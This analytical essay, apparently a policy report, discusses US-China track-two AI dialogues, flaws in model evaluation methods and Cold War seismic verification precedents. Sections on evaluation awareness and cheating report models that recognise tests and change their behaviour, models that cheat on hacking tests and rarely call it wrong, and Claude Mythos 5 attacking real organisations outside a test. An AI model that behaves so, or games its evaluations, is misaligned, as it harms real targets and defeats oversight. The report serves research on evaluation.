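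The same group noticed that the Chinese word for "safety", 安全 (*anquan*), also means "security", and that it doesn't exactly match what Americans mean by "AI security", which centres on weapons, hacking and loss of control. A Chinese laboratory and CAISI could therefore agree to exchange "safety tests" but test quite different things.

### Whether the talks influenced governments

Participants often say these dialogues prepared the way for official ones. An anonymous participant in the Thailand talks told DefenseScoop that AI probably wouldn't have been among the results of Biden and Xi's 2023 summit without track-two talks. The participant said the subject was so complicated that officials had to become comfortable with it before recommending it to their leaders. A commentary in China-US Focus also credits unofficial talks with laying "an important foundation" for official dialogue.

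MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, say the Brookings-Tsinghua talks helped prepare the Geneva meeting. They don't present themselves as participants in the talks, but they write for Brookings. Their only evidence is the order of events, and other developments could also explain why the meeting followed the talks. ChatGPT had made AI a subject for heads of government by 2023, and both countries signed a declaration on AI risks at Britain's safety summit two weeks before Biden met Xi.

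The Geneva meeting also counts against any strong claim of influence. Hass, who has spent seven years in the Brookings dialogue, called the official meeting "shambolic" and said the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda. More than four years of unofficial talks should have helped to prevent that mismatch. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, which Hass and Kahl published a month before the meeting, had urged the governments to narrow the gaps in their understanding of military AI. Geneva did focus on military AI, so track two may have helped to choose the subject, but it evidently didn't prepare the delegations to discuss it.

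The evidence that track-two dialogues had influence is somewhat stronger for the November 2024 statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Brookings dialogue focused mainly on military AI, and China Daily reports that its members had identified areas of agreement on AI in national security. In January 2024, Hass and Graham Webster called for common expectations about military automation.

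However, the idea was already public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed the same commitment in Axios' *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like* (2024), nine months before the leaders made it. He recommended it because it was symbolic and required little of either government. The United States had already adopted the rule for its own weapons in 2022. Kimmel adds that the governments had a working group on nuclear command and control in 2024, so officials could have drafted the commitment without outside help. None of these accounts cites a negotiator or a document that traces the commitment to an unofficial meeting. Track two probably made the statement a little easier to reach, but the leaders might well have agreed to it anyway.

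In a more recent parallel, the digital economy group recommended talks on evaluation methods, and thirteen months later Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange testing practices. He was speaking to the National Committee, which had convened the group's American side. His staff may have got the idea from the recommendation, but they may equally have found it elsewhere, since Brookings and several Tsinghua scholars had proposed something similar by then.

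Influence on Beijing is even harder to judge. The organisers of the 2024 Beijing meeting report that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the scientists' red lines, but this is their own account, and expressing enthusiasm doesn't commit officials to anything. Chinese leaders also hear from scientists without foreigners present. Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025 and warned that summer about losing control of AI that improves itself, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. If Chinese policy moves in the direction the dialogues recommend, the reason may be advice from people like Zheng rather than the dialogues.

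### Limits, and what members say in reply

Track-two members can't commit anybody, but Edelman sees an advantage in this because governments can watch an idea being tried out and have "total deniability" if it fails. Edelman, a former official, adds that officials don't have time for 100-hour discussions or 50-page studies. His argument is persuasive for developing ideas, but less so for work that needs permission. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports Kyle Chan of Brookings's argument that a "green light from the top in China" matters a great deal. A scientist at a state-backed laboratory might want that approval even before joining an unofficial test.

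Members also have no special access to models. Company scientists attend some meetings, but Bowman's attendance in Venice didn't give anyone there the right to examine an unreleased Claude model. An unofficial group would have to use open-weight models and services its members can lawfully buy, which would be enough to compare methods.

Chinese members tend to be closer to their government than Americans are to theirs, as Soviet scientists were at Pugwash. Guest and colleagues expected this closeness to limit what Chinese members could say and to affect how others heard them. The usual reply is that a well-connected scientist can carry an idea to people with power. The former official in the Thailand talks assumed that somebody at every meeting was there to collect information on the Americans, but didn't mind, because a report sent through Chinese intelligence would arrive faster.

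Many of the same people return to these dialogues. Of the 33 people whom the IDAIS website lists as signing in Venice, 19 had signed at least one of the two earlier statements, and 11, including two who run the Safe AI Forum, had signed both. Repeated contact builds trust, and Hass says that several rounds can seem to achieve nothing before one makes a sudden advance. But another statement of agreement adds little when the group already agrees. China Focus points out that the Americans in these talks rarely mix with the security analysts who brief Congress, and that nobody has a way to pass the Brookings-Tsinghua definitions on to the people who write standards at NIST.

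Visa restrictions also make it harder to meet. The digital economy group asked the United States to ease visas for Chinese AI and semiconductor scholars who want to attend conferences, and to avoid unjustified refusals. Organisers can avoid US visa problems by meeting in Munich or Venice, but Chinese limits on who may leave the country would still apply. Much of the work of comparing tests could happen online, where the Brookings dialogue met during the pandemic.

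A more serious worry is that talks become a substitute for action. The London meeting was the fifth in its series, and the scientists there still found existing safeguards "far from adequate". A government could welcome such statements for years without changing its policy. The digital economy group took the opposite view in 2025, before the governments agreed to their own dialogue. It said official contacts were so poor that unofficial ones were often the "only functioning venue" for serious discussion. None of the sources gives an example of officials postponing a decision because unofficial talks were under way, so the drawback is more likely to be that the talks take up the time of a small number of experts.

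### No joint test so far

None of these dialogues has published a joint test of an AI model or a detailed comparison of the two countries' methods. The Thailand group's guidelines concern weapons, and the digital economy group recommended comparing evaluation methods but didn't compare them itself. Concordia AI reports that experts at a forum in China discussed making safety tests interoperable across borders and agreed that existing methods were insufficient and ad hoc. They didn't try to reconcile any particular tests.

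People close to these talks still describe joint testing as something for the future. A group could have gone further in private, since the rules protect what members say, but the participants would want to publish the results of a joint test. Dong, from the Tsinghua side, argues for rigorous evaluation before release and for third-party tests that others can replicate. Xiao Qian, who helps lead that side, urged the two countries in 2026 to "support joint discussions on AI evaluation and safety testing". In October Sheehan suggested technical exchanges on how to evaluate the risk of losing control and how to test models that may behave differently once they recognise a test.

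## What evaluation researchers could work out together unofficially

The technical exchanges that Sheehan suggested could start with common flaws in testing methods, which affect evaluators in both countries and aren't secret. A team working alone can miss such a flaw because its own results are consistent. It learns more when a second team tests the same model and gets a different result. Track-two researchers can do most of this work with open-weight models, which aren't far behind closed ones, at least in hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

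### Weak elicitation and agent set-ups

Elicitation is weak when testers stop looking for better prompts and tools too early, and they can't tell from a low score whether they did. *Frontier Lag* (2026) warns that unless testers report how they elicited a model's capabilities, their claims about those capabilities describe only a test configuration. For an agent, much of that configuration is the *scaffold*, the software that gives the model its tools, passes back the results and controls when it stops.

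Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 percent of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4 percent with Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). On another benchmark, it scored 52.1 percent with one scaffold and 57.8 percent with another. The lower-scoring scaffold fed the model about 65 times as many tokens, according to *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), so a large token budget doesn't guarantee good elicitation.

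A change of scaffold can also change which model looks best. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks. They measured how well two scaffolds agree on the ranking of the same models, where 1 is perfect agreement, and got figures from 0.151 to 0.852 depending on the benchmark. A slightly simplified version of their formula for the reliability of a ranking shows why more tasks don't cure this:

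*R* = *M* / (*M* + *T*/*t* + *S*/*s* + *E*/(*ts*))

*M* is the variance from real differences between models. *T* comes from models that happen to suit particular tasks, *S* from models that happen to suit particular scaffolds, and *E* from everything else. The testers use *t* tasks and *s* scaffolds. As they add tasks, *T*/*t* and *E*/(*ts*) shrink towards zero, but *S*/*s* does not change. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10. A second team with its own scaffold reduces *S*/*s*, the error that more tasks can't reduce.

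Changing the scaffold doesn't always have a large effect. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that it affected cost more than accuracy for open-weight models. However, every model in their main results solved at least 87 percent of the tasks, which left little room for accuracy to differ. Small tests can also exaggerate the effect. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), a new scaffold moved one model's score by up to 27 points, but the test had only 15 tasks, and chance alone could move a score by about 13 points.

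Testers may also tune their prompts to the models they know best. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) found that prompts that worked well on one model could do little better than guessing on another. An American team that practises on Claude and GPT might therefore underestimate Qwen or GLM, and a Chinese team might underestimate Claude or GPT. Each team could check for this by running the other's set-up, apart from any prompts too sensitive to share.

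### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user, hide an ability, or cheat because it thinks nothing real is at stake. The problem has grown quickly. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that several properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening. In a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of episodes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these findings, adds that some of the properties are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

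The 96 percent figure doesn't measure how often the model changed its behaviour. Anthropic examined the same model's internal states and found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, up from 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for still not saying how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. The two teams published different percentages for the same model because they counted different things. American and Chinese testers would need to agree on what to count before comparing results.

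A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so reading what it writes isn't enough to tell whether it has. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Its predecessor identified tests less often (72 percent) but mentioned it more often (11 percent).

There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs in a programming environment that made cheating possible, but in 7 percent after one line was added saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. peralice spent only a couple of days on the experiment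 and calls the result very tentative.

Open-weight models recognise tests too. Li and colleagues showed 12 models a mix of test transcripts and real conversations and scored how well each told them apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The four open models scored from 0.78 to 0.81, within the full group's range of 0.76 to 0.89. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open-weight models it examined, including two of Alibaba's, distinguish internally between tests and real use.

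But recognising an evaluation may have less effect on open-weight models' behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers added or removed statements in open-weight models' reasoning that they were being evaluated, and the answers hardly changed. A US-China exercise on open-weight models could therefore develop ways to measure the problem but understate how serious it is in the best closed models.

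The second team mainly contributes tests that look different from the first team's. A model may have learned the style of one laboratory's prompts from published examples. If it behaves well in American tests and badly in Chinese tests of the same thing, the testers have reason to suspect it recognised the American ones. A Chinese team could also supply realistic Mandarin conversations for comparison, with the users' consent. The choice of comparison material matters, because Li and colleagues found that 11 percent of the variation in their measure came from which model had produced the real conversations.

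Two teams can also disagree usefully about the same transcripts, as AISI and Anthropic did this year. In 9 of 43 runs of a British hacking test, Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations outside the test. Both institutions investigated and published their findings side by side in October, Anthropic's as *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). They agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

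*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a British study, found that the model often justified its attacks by reasoning that its targets were simulated. But it also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The study advises testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it thought nothing was real. American and Chinese testers could decide in advance whether to follow that rule, since it can completely change a model's result.

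### Leaked questions and unreliable graders

Once a test question is public, its answer may end up in a model's training data, or a model with internet access may look it up. Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied published solutions word for word on 351 of the tasks it had solved. When they blocked the site it was copying from, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

Leakage of test tasks into training data leaves no record, unlike copying during a test. A second team can help detect it by writing new tasks to the same specification. Suppose a model scores 80 percent on the public tasks and 65 percent on the new ones. The new tasks might be harder, so the teams also run an older model trained before the public tasks appeared. If the older model scores 40 percent on both sets, they are about equally hard, and leakage probably explains most of the newer model's 15-point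 gap.

The tasks and their graders can also be wrong. Dan and colleagues had to repair or discard 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark that developers cite widely. In 247 of these, the main fault lay in the grading program or the test environment. In another 141, the grader checked for something that the instructions never mentioned. People who write a task know what they meant, so they easily miss gaps in the instructions. Dan and colleagues therefore had a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, solve each rewritten task from the text alone. American and Chinese teams could test each other's tasks this way.

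AI graders make subtler mistakes. In July, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* described using an AI monitor to look for cheating in hacking tests. All five models cheated at least sometimes (Constantin (2026), *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Because the monitor misses some cases, AISI treats the rates as minimums, and its staff also read transcripts by hand. Asking the models about their own cheating didn't help much, since they described it as wrong less than half the time.

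Two teams with different AI graders can report different scores for identical answers. Let *p* be the true share of correct answers, *a* the share of correct answers that the grader passes, and *b* the share of wrong answers that it passes. The reported score is *q* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. If half the answers are correct, a grader that passes 95 percent of correct answers and 20 percent of wrong ones gives a score of 57.5 percent, while a grader that passes 85 percent of correct answers and 5 percent of wrong ones gives 45 percent.

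The teams can correct for this if people from both sides first grade a shared sample, which gives an estimate of *a* and *b* for each grader. They can then work backwards from each reported score with *p* = (*q* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*), which gives 50 percent in both cases. The correction depends on the people agreeing on their grades, and members of the International Network did not always agree.

### Languages and thresholds

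The network found that faulty translation can make a model look less safe or less able in one language. Two bilingual teams can narrow down why a model scores lower in one language by comparing results task by task. If every model solves a task in English but fails it in Mandarin, the translation is probably faulty. If only one model does, that model may be weak in Mandarin.

Translation also makes a test look bigger than it is. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined a set of 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, or 2,500 items in all. The items aren't independent, because a question that is hard for a model in English is usually hard for it in Chinese too. Miller calculated that the true margin of error was 1.88 times what it would be if the items were independent, so the 2,500 items carried about as much information as 700 independent questions.

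Thresholds are often too vague for two teams to apply in the same way. One team can read a limit of "significant help to a well-funded group" as a week's work, and another as a year's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 50 percent for how it monitors its indicators of risk. It gave the framework 75 percent for matching elicitation to what attackers could do, but the framework did not specify the resources it assumed attackers would have.

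Two teams can agree on a numerical threshold and still interpret the same result differently. Suppose both set the threshold for concern at 55 percent and the model solves 50 of 100 tasks. Because of chance, the model's true success rate could be anywhere between about 40 and 60 percent. One team might report that the model is below the threshold, while a more cautious team reports that it can't rule out a dangerous level, and neither would be mistaken. The teams could find such differences with little effort by writing ten imaginary sets of results, deciding separately which ones should cause concern, and comparing their answers.

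### When chance explains the gap

Before looking for any of these faults, two teams should check whether their results differ by more than chance would explain. For example, if each team tests the same model on its own random sample of 100 tasks from one large pool, the first might score it at 50 percent and the second at 60.

The *standard error* measures how far chance typically moves a score. For a score *p* on *n* tasks it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives 5.0 points for the first team and 4.9 for the second. For the difference between two separate samples, the teams square the two errors, add them and take the square root:

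√(5.0² + 4.9²) ≈ 7.0 points

The 10-point gap is only 1.4 times the standard error of the difference. If the two teams' methods were equally good, chance would still produce a gap of at least 10 points about 15 percent of the time, so chance could easily explain this one. With 400 tasks each, the standard error falls to about 3.5 points. Chance would then produce a gap that large only about four times in a thousand, and the teams should look for another cause.

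They can learn more from fewer tasks if they both run the same ones. Suppose they share 100 tasks and again score 50 and 60 percent:

| | Second team: pass | Second team: fail |
|---|---|---|
| First team: pass | 45 | 5 |
| First team: fail | 15 | 35 |

The teams got the same result on 80 tasks, so the gap comes from the other 20. If their methods were equally good, those 20 should split like coin tosses, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would happen only about 4 percent of the time. Miller's formula for comparing results task by task gives the gap a standard error of √((0.20 − 0.10²)/100), or 4.4 points. With separate samples, each team would need about 260 tasks to match that precision.

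Shared tasks work better because tasks differ in difficulty. If each team draws its own sample, one may get easier tasks and be unable to tell whether it scored higher because of luck or a better method. Using the same tasks removes that difference in difficulty. The advantage is large when the two teams mostly pass and fail the same tasks, and disappears if their results are unrelated. The teams also get a list of 20 tasks whose transcripts they can read side by side.

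Averaging several answers to each question also makes scores less noisy. In one of Miller's examples, using four answers instead of one halves the variance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that combining averaging with question-by-question comparison can reveal differences several times smaller than could otherwise be detected.

Published margins of error may be too small, though. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations understate their standard errors by 40 to 60 percent. If the true error in the 400-task example were 7 points instead of 3.5, chance would again be a plausible explanation. Two teams can at least calculate the error the same way by using the same free software, such as *evalci* (2026).

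### An illustrative exercise

In a hypothetical exercise, an American and a Chinese university team test two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from China and OpenAI's gpt-oss. They use the harmless test for cheating, in which a model must fix a faulty program without changing the program's automatic checks.

1. *Agree on the protocol.* The teams write down what they want to know: how often each model repairs the program, and how often it cheats. They define cheating with a dozen sample transcripts. They decide that a gap under 10 points isn't worth explaining, and they lodge a dated copy of the protocol with a third party.

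2. *Write and check the tasks.* Each team writes 130 tasks. Someone from the other team solves each one from the instructions alone, and the teams drop any task whose checks reject a good solution. They keep 200 for the exercise and set aside 40 that neither team will publish. This is the most laborious step. Dan and colleagues' engineers spent 404 hours on 200 suspect tasks, about two hours each.

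3. *Translate.* Every task exists in English and Mandarin, and a person completes it in both languages. In the statistics, the two versions count as one task.

4. *Run a shared set-up.* Both teams download the same files and run them with one agreed scaffold, without internet access. Each makes six attempts at every task. In three of the six, the prompt includes a sentence saying that the task is part of a benchmark.

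5. *Run separate set-ups.* Each team then uses whatever scaffold and prompts it thinks best, without telling the other.

6. *Swap.* Each team runs the other's set-up on its own computers. With two models, two languages, six attempts and three set-ups, each team has now made 14,400 runs.

7. *Grade.* A program decides whether the repair works. People from both teams separately grade the same 200 transcripts for cheating, and the teams use those grades to correct their AI graders.

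8. *Publish.* The teams tell the two developers first, then release the tasks, settings, transcripts and results. Where they still disagree, each explains its view in its own words, and neither can veto the other's text.

The exercise separates causes that a simple comparison of scores would mix together.

| What the teams see | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Different scores with the shared set-up | A hidden difference in files, settings or computers |
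| Same scores with the shared set-up, different ones with their own | Elicitation |
| After the swap, the higher score follows the set-up | The scaffold or prompts |
| After the swap, the higher score stays with the team | Something in how that team runs its tests |
| Less cheating when the prompt mentions a benchmark | Evaluation awareness |
| Different cheating rates from the same transcripts | Graders, or the definition of cheating |

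The two teams might publish a disagreement like this one. Both find that a model repaired 62 percent of the programs, but the Americans report that it cheated in 14 percent of runs and the Chinese report 9 percent, because the Chinese team doesn't count removing a check that was itself faulty. Readers can look at the transcripts of the disputed runs and decide who is right.

Even harmless tasks need a sealed environment. After the Mythos 5 incident, AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests until it had tightened internet access and begun to monitor runs as they happened, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The exercise avoids most of this danger because program repair doesn't require an internet connection. Choosing program repair also limits what evaluators can learn from the exercise, since a method that works for it may fail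 for an open-ended biology question that no program can grade.

### Carnegie's case for safety in parallel

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, makes the fullest argument for exchanges of this kind. He expects the most important decisions to be made within each country, because neither can currently bind the other. He thinks it is more important that both countries get better at building AI safely than that they do the same things. He thinks shared approaches to testing for dangerous abilities could be among the most valuable results of any contact. He would have governments handle the sensitive subjects and track-two groups handle the rest.

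Sheehan's rule for what to share is that if a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, Americans should probably want even an adversary to use it. Nobody can measure safety and capability on one scale, so the numbers are only a way of thinking about the choice. The rule works quite well as a rough guide for fixing flaws in evaluation methods, because correct error bars, better translations and calibrated graders make a model hardly any more capable. A better scaffold plainly can make a model more capable, so the teams in the illustration should use ordinary scaffolds that they are content to publish.

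Sheehan also distinguishes trust from confidence. In a long technical conversation, American officials can tell whether their Chinese counterparts understand a risk and have worked on it, without having to believe Chinese assurances. Comparing tests in detail helps because bluffing is hard. A team that can explain why its score fell when it changed the scaffold has almost certainly run the experiment. Sheehan admits that understanding a risk doesn't guarantee action, and that the approach may not be enough if the technology moves quickly.

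Sheehan expects both countries to learn from an exchange. China has four years of experience with compulsory model registration and testing, and he thinks the next advance in testing could come from there. This is a better argument for an exchange than generosity, since American testers would want to hear about such an advance early.

Others reach similar conclusions for different reasons. Daniel Castro of ITIF, a Washington think tank, argued in 2025 that the two countries could do joint red-team testing without shared laws. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejects arms control as a model for AI, partly because negotiators lack the data for it. According to China Daily, he told a Brookings audience that standards and guidelines were more realistic. A shared method for calculating margins of error would be a modest example of such a standard.

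### The Tsinghua proposals and scenario exercises

Chinese scholars have proposed more specific arrangements. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, suggests a joint technical working group that meets regularly to bring the two countries' evaluation methods closer together. She also wants places, online or in third countries, where experts can disagree openly and compare methods without damaging their institutions or their chances of future travel. An unofficial group could work out the details first, then give the official group a protocol that has already worked in a trial.

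Xiao thinks the main obstacles are more political than technical. That is probably true of getting permission, but AISI and Anthropic had no political dispute and still couldn't agree on why newer models behaved better.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports mutual exchange of evaluation methods and red-teaming, but says China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. An American team that arrived with a finished protocol would be presenting China with such a framework. This is a practical reason for each side to write half the tasks.

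The scenario exercises that Xiao has proposed could be joint, with both groups taking part in one simulation, or parallel, with each group running the same script at home and exchanging notes afterwards. The script might begin with a laboratory in Shanghai noticing that an agent under test has contacted an outside server. An hour later, the American group learns that someone is probing a hospital's network from a Chinese address, but neither group knows what the other has seen.

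The organisers record when each group would warn the other, what evidence it would ask for, and what it would refuse to hand over. If the Chinese group waits six hours to confirm that the agent was its own, while the American group treats the probe as an attack after two hours, the two countries would learn something useful about their incident channel at no risk. The parallel version is easier to arrange because nobody has to travel or reveal internal procedures in real time, but the organisers can't see how each group reacts to the other's messages.

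Testers can make these exercises more realistic by supplying transcripts from real evaluations. Testers can also learn from the exercises, because a group deciding when to raise the alarm is setting a threshold for concern. However, participants know that the crisis is imaginary, so they may be bolder or more cooperative than they would be in a real one.

### Training to the test, and propaganda

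Critics could object that shared methods help developers train models to pass the tests, so that a model stops cheating only where testers look. Some evidence supports this concern. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites research suggesting that what a model learns about evaluations in training can make it behave more safely in tests, even when it doesn't mention being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) notes that in an OpenAI experiment, training against scheming reduced models' covert behaviour but also made them better at recognising their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from awareness of the test.

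The objection is strong against sharing tasks or describing the clues by which a model could recognise them, but weak against sharing the rest. A developer can't train a model to exploit a correct standard error, and a calibrated grader is harder to fool than an uncalibrated one. The 40 unpublished tasks in the illustration are a partial safeguard. If next year's models do much better on the 200 published tasks than on those 40, the teams will know that developers have trained on the published ones. Each unpublished set works only while it stays secret, so the teams would have to keep writing new ones.

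The other objection is that officials or companies will turn the results into propaganda. Both countries already use security findings against each other's products. Xiao notes that Alibaba banned Claude internally after a Chinese vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in it, and that American officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models. A joint finding that GLM-5.2 cheats more than gpt-oss would soon appear in a press release, backed by the authority of the Chinese scientists involved, who might face consequences at home.

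The teams can reduce this danger through what they choose to measure. A first exercise could report how far each model's score moves when the scaffold, language or grader changes, without ranking the models. Politicians would have little use for a finding that scores moved by nine points when the scaffold changed. The teams could also refer to the models by letters, as the International Network did, but the transcripts might reveal which models they came from. The teams would then have to choose between keeping the models anonymous and releasing all the evidence.

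Someone could still quote one side's paragraph and ignore the other's. But a joint report would put the reply on the same page as the criticism. National tests already produce one-sided claims, and the criticised country can only reply later, in a separate document that few of the same readers will see.

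## Earlier technical cooperation between rival powers

If American and Chinese researchers compare their tests unofficially, the work will matter most if their governments later adopt it. Some advocates are encouraged by Cold War precedents. Siddiqui and colleagues, for example, cite American and Soviet work on preventing accidental nuclear explosions as evidence that rivals can cooperate even on matters tied to their rivalry. Such cooperation is possible, but past cases only partly support the idea that scientists prepare the way for officials.

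### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield (explosive energy) of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate didn't approve the treaty until 1990, partly because some senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests well enough. American analysts estimated yields from seismic waves that reached stations outside the Soviet Union, using a formula of this form:

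*M* = *A* + *B* log *q* + bias correction

*M* is the measured magnitude, *q* is the yield in kilotons, and *A* and *B* are constants that analysts derived from explosions of known yield, mostly in Nevada. Hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves, but the rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan doesn't, so the same bomb produces a higher magnitude there. Using the Nevada formula for other sites can therefore greatly overstate yields. It put an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska at 300 kilotons, according to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993). A review panel accepted the need for a correction in 1977 but chose one only about half as large as the data suggested. From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

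A few Soviet explosions of known yield would have corrected the formula, and seismometers inside the Soviet Union would have made each reading more precise. In 1979 the Soviet Union accepted an American proposal for a seismic station in Obninsk, Russia. The United States then withdrew the proposal because the equipment fell under export controls it had imposed after the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan.

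On May 28, 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American non-profit, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main nuclear test site. The aim was to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban. By mid-July the Americans had placed about a dozen seismic devices in the hills of Kazakhstan, the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported. The permanent instruments would sit in 300-foot boreholes and detect explosions as small as a few tons, according to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986). The report put the first year's cost at $2.4 million.

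The Soviet Union had suspended nuclear testing in August 1985 and didn't resume until February 1987, so at first the stations had no Soviet tests to measure. In September 1987 the two teams set off three large chemical explosions to check how sensitive the instruments were. The project's clearest result was political, since it showed that Moscow would let Americans run seismometers next to its test site.

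### Two governments measure each other's bombs

The Reagan administration preferred an on-site method called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and the rate at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The administration said CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, compared with a factor of 2 for seismology. However, a one-metre error in the distance between bomb and cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

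In December 1987 the two governments agreed to try their methods on real explosions in the Joint Verification Experiment. The United States exploded a bomb in Nevada on August 17, 1988, and the Soviet Union exploded one near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on September 14. Scientists from each country went to the other's site to measure the yield and discuss the results, according to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988).

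CORRTEX measurements gave the Nevada explosion a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit of 150. Soviet seismologists, using distant stations, estimated 140 kilotons. The Soviet news agency TASS reported both figures under the headline "American CORRTEX Registers American 'Violation'". The State Department said the test had complied with the treaty. That was plausible because, given the method's stated error, a bomb well under 150 kilotons could have produced the CORRTEX readings.

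Outsiders learned less about the Soviet explosion. *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* (Sykes and Ekstrom, 1989) calculated a yield of 113 kilotons from its seismic waves. The US government refused to release the explosion's yield, or the yields Moscow had given it for five earlier tests. A Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) scientist testified that Soviet officials had been willing to publish them. A lawsuit to obtain the figures failed after the Soviet Union dissolved. The results of a joint AI test may likewise stay secret even if one government agrees to publish them.

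On the day of the second explosion, without waiting for a careful comparison, the White House declared that the experiments had demonstrated CORRTEX's effectiveness and urged Moscow to accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988).

### Whether the scientists prepared the way

Amramina and Pilipenko (2018), in *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests*, argue that the scientists' project restarted the stalled negotiations and achieved what politicians couldn't. Both authors held posts at the Moscow institute whose seismologists worked with NRDC. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab* gives a different origin for the governments' experiment. In its account, scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories came to Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats, and the two sides decided to use test explosions to settle their disagreement.

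The dates support the second account. President Reagan invited the Soviets to watch a CORRTEX demonstration in April 1986, a month before NRDC signed its agreement. That autumn his administration refused to let Soviet seismologists visit NRDC's proposed sites around the Nevada test site unless they also watched CORRTEX. The official experiment therefore grew mainly out of a proposal that competed with the private one. NRDC may still have made it easier for Moscow to accept foreign instruments, but a Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine that his government also wanted to avoid offending Washington while it sought cuts in missiles and conventional forces.

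The two methods also served different policies. CORRTEX works only when the tester announces the explosion and allows a hole beside it, so it can't detect a secret test or help enforce a complete ban. Some American officials saw this as an advantage, because time spent on CORRTEX delayed talks about a ban. Van der Vink and Paine make this argument, and both had a stake in it: Paine worked for NRDC, and van der Vink for IRIS, a consortium of universities that promoted seismic stations. But they quote a Pentagon official who described the same thinking in print soon after leaving the administration.

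NRDC's influence is much clearer on another official project. Once Moscow had shown it would allow foreign stations, IRIS negotiated to install more. In April 1988 IRIS and the US Geological Survey, a government agency, set up a Joint Seismic Program with the Soviet Academy. They planned about 20 stations on Soviet territory, and a comparable number in the United States sent data to the Soviet side. In this case unofficial work led to official work because it gave the agency a working project to join.

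Getting US seismic stations into the Soviet Union took two years. In 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 stations there. The White House rejected the idea, while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory.

### What nuclear tests and AI tests have in common

The closest AI counterpart to NRDC's seismic stations would be a joint exercise by university teams, with a protocol that CAISI and a Chinese state laboratory could later adopt. Analysts misjudged the yields of Soviet bombs because they had fitted their formula mostly to tests in Nevada, where the rock is different. Testers who develop their prompts on American models may similarly misjudge Chinese models.

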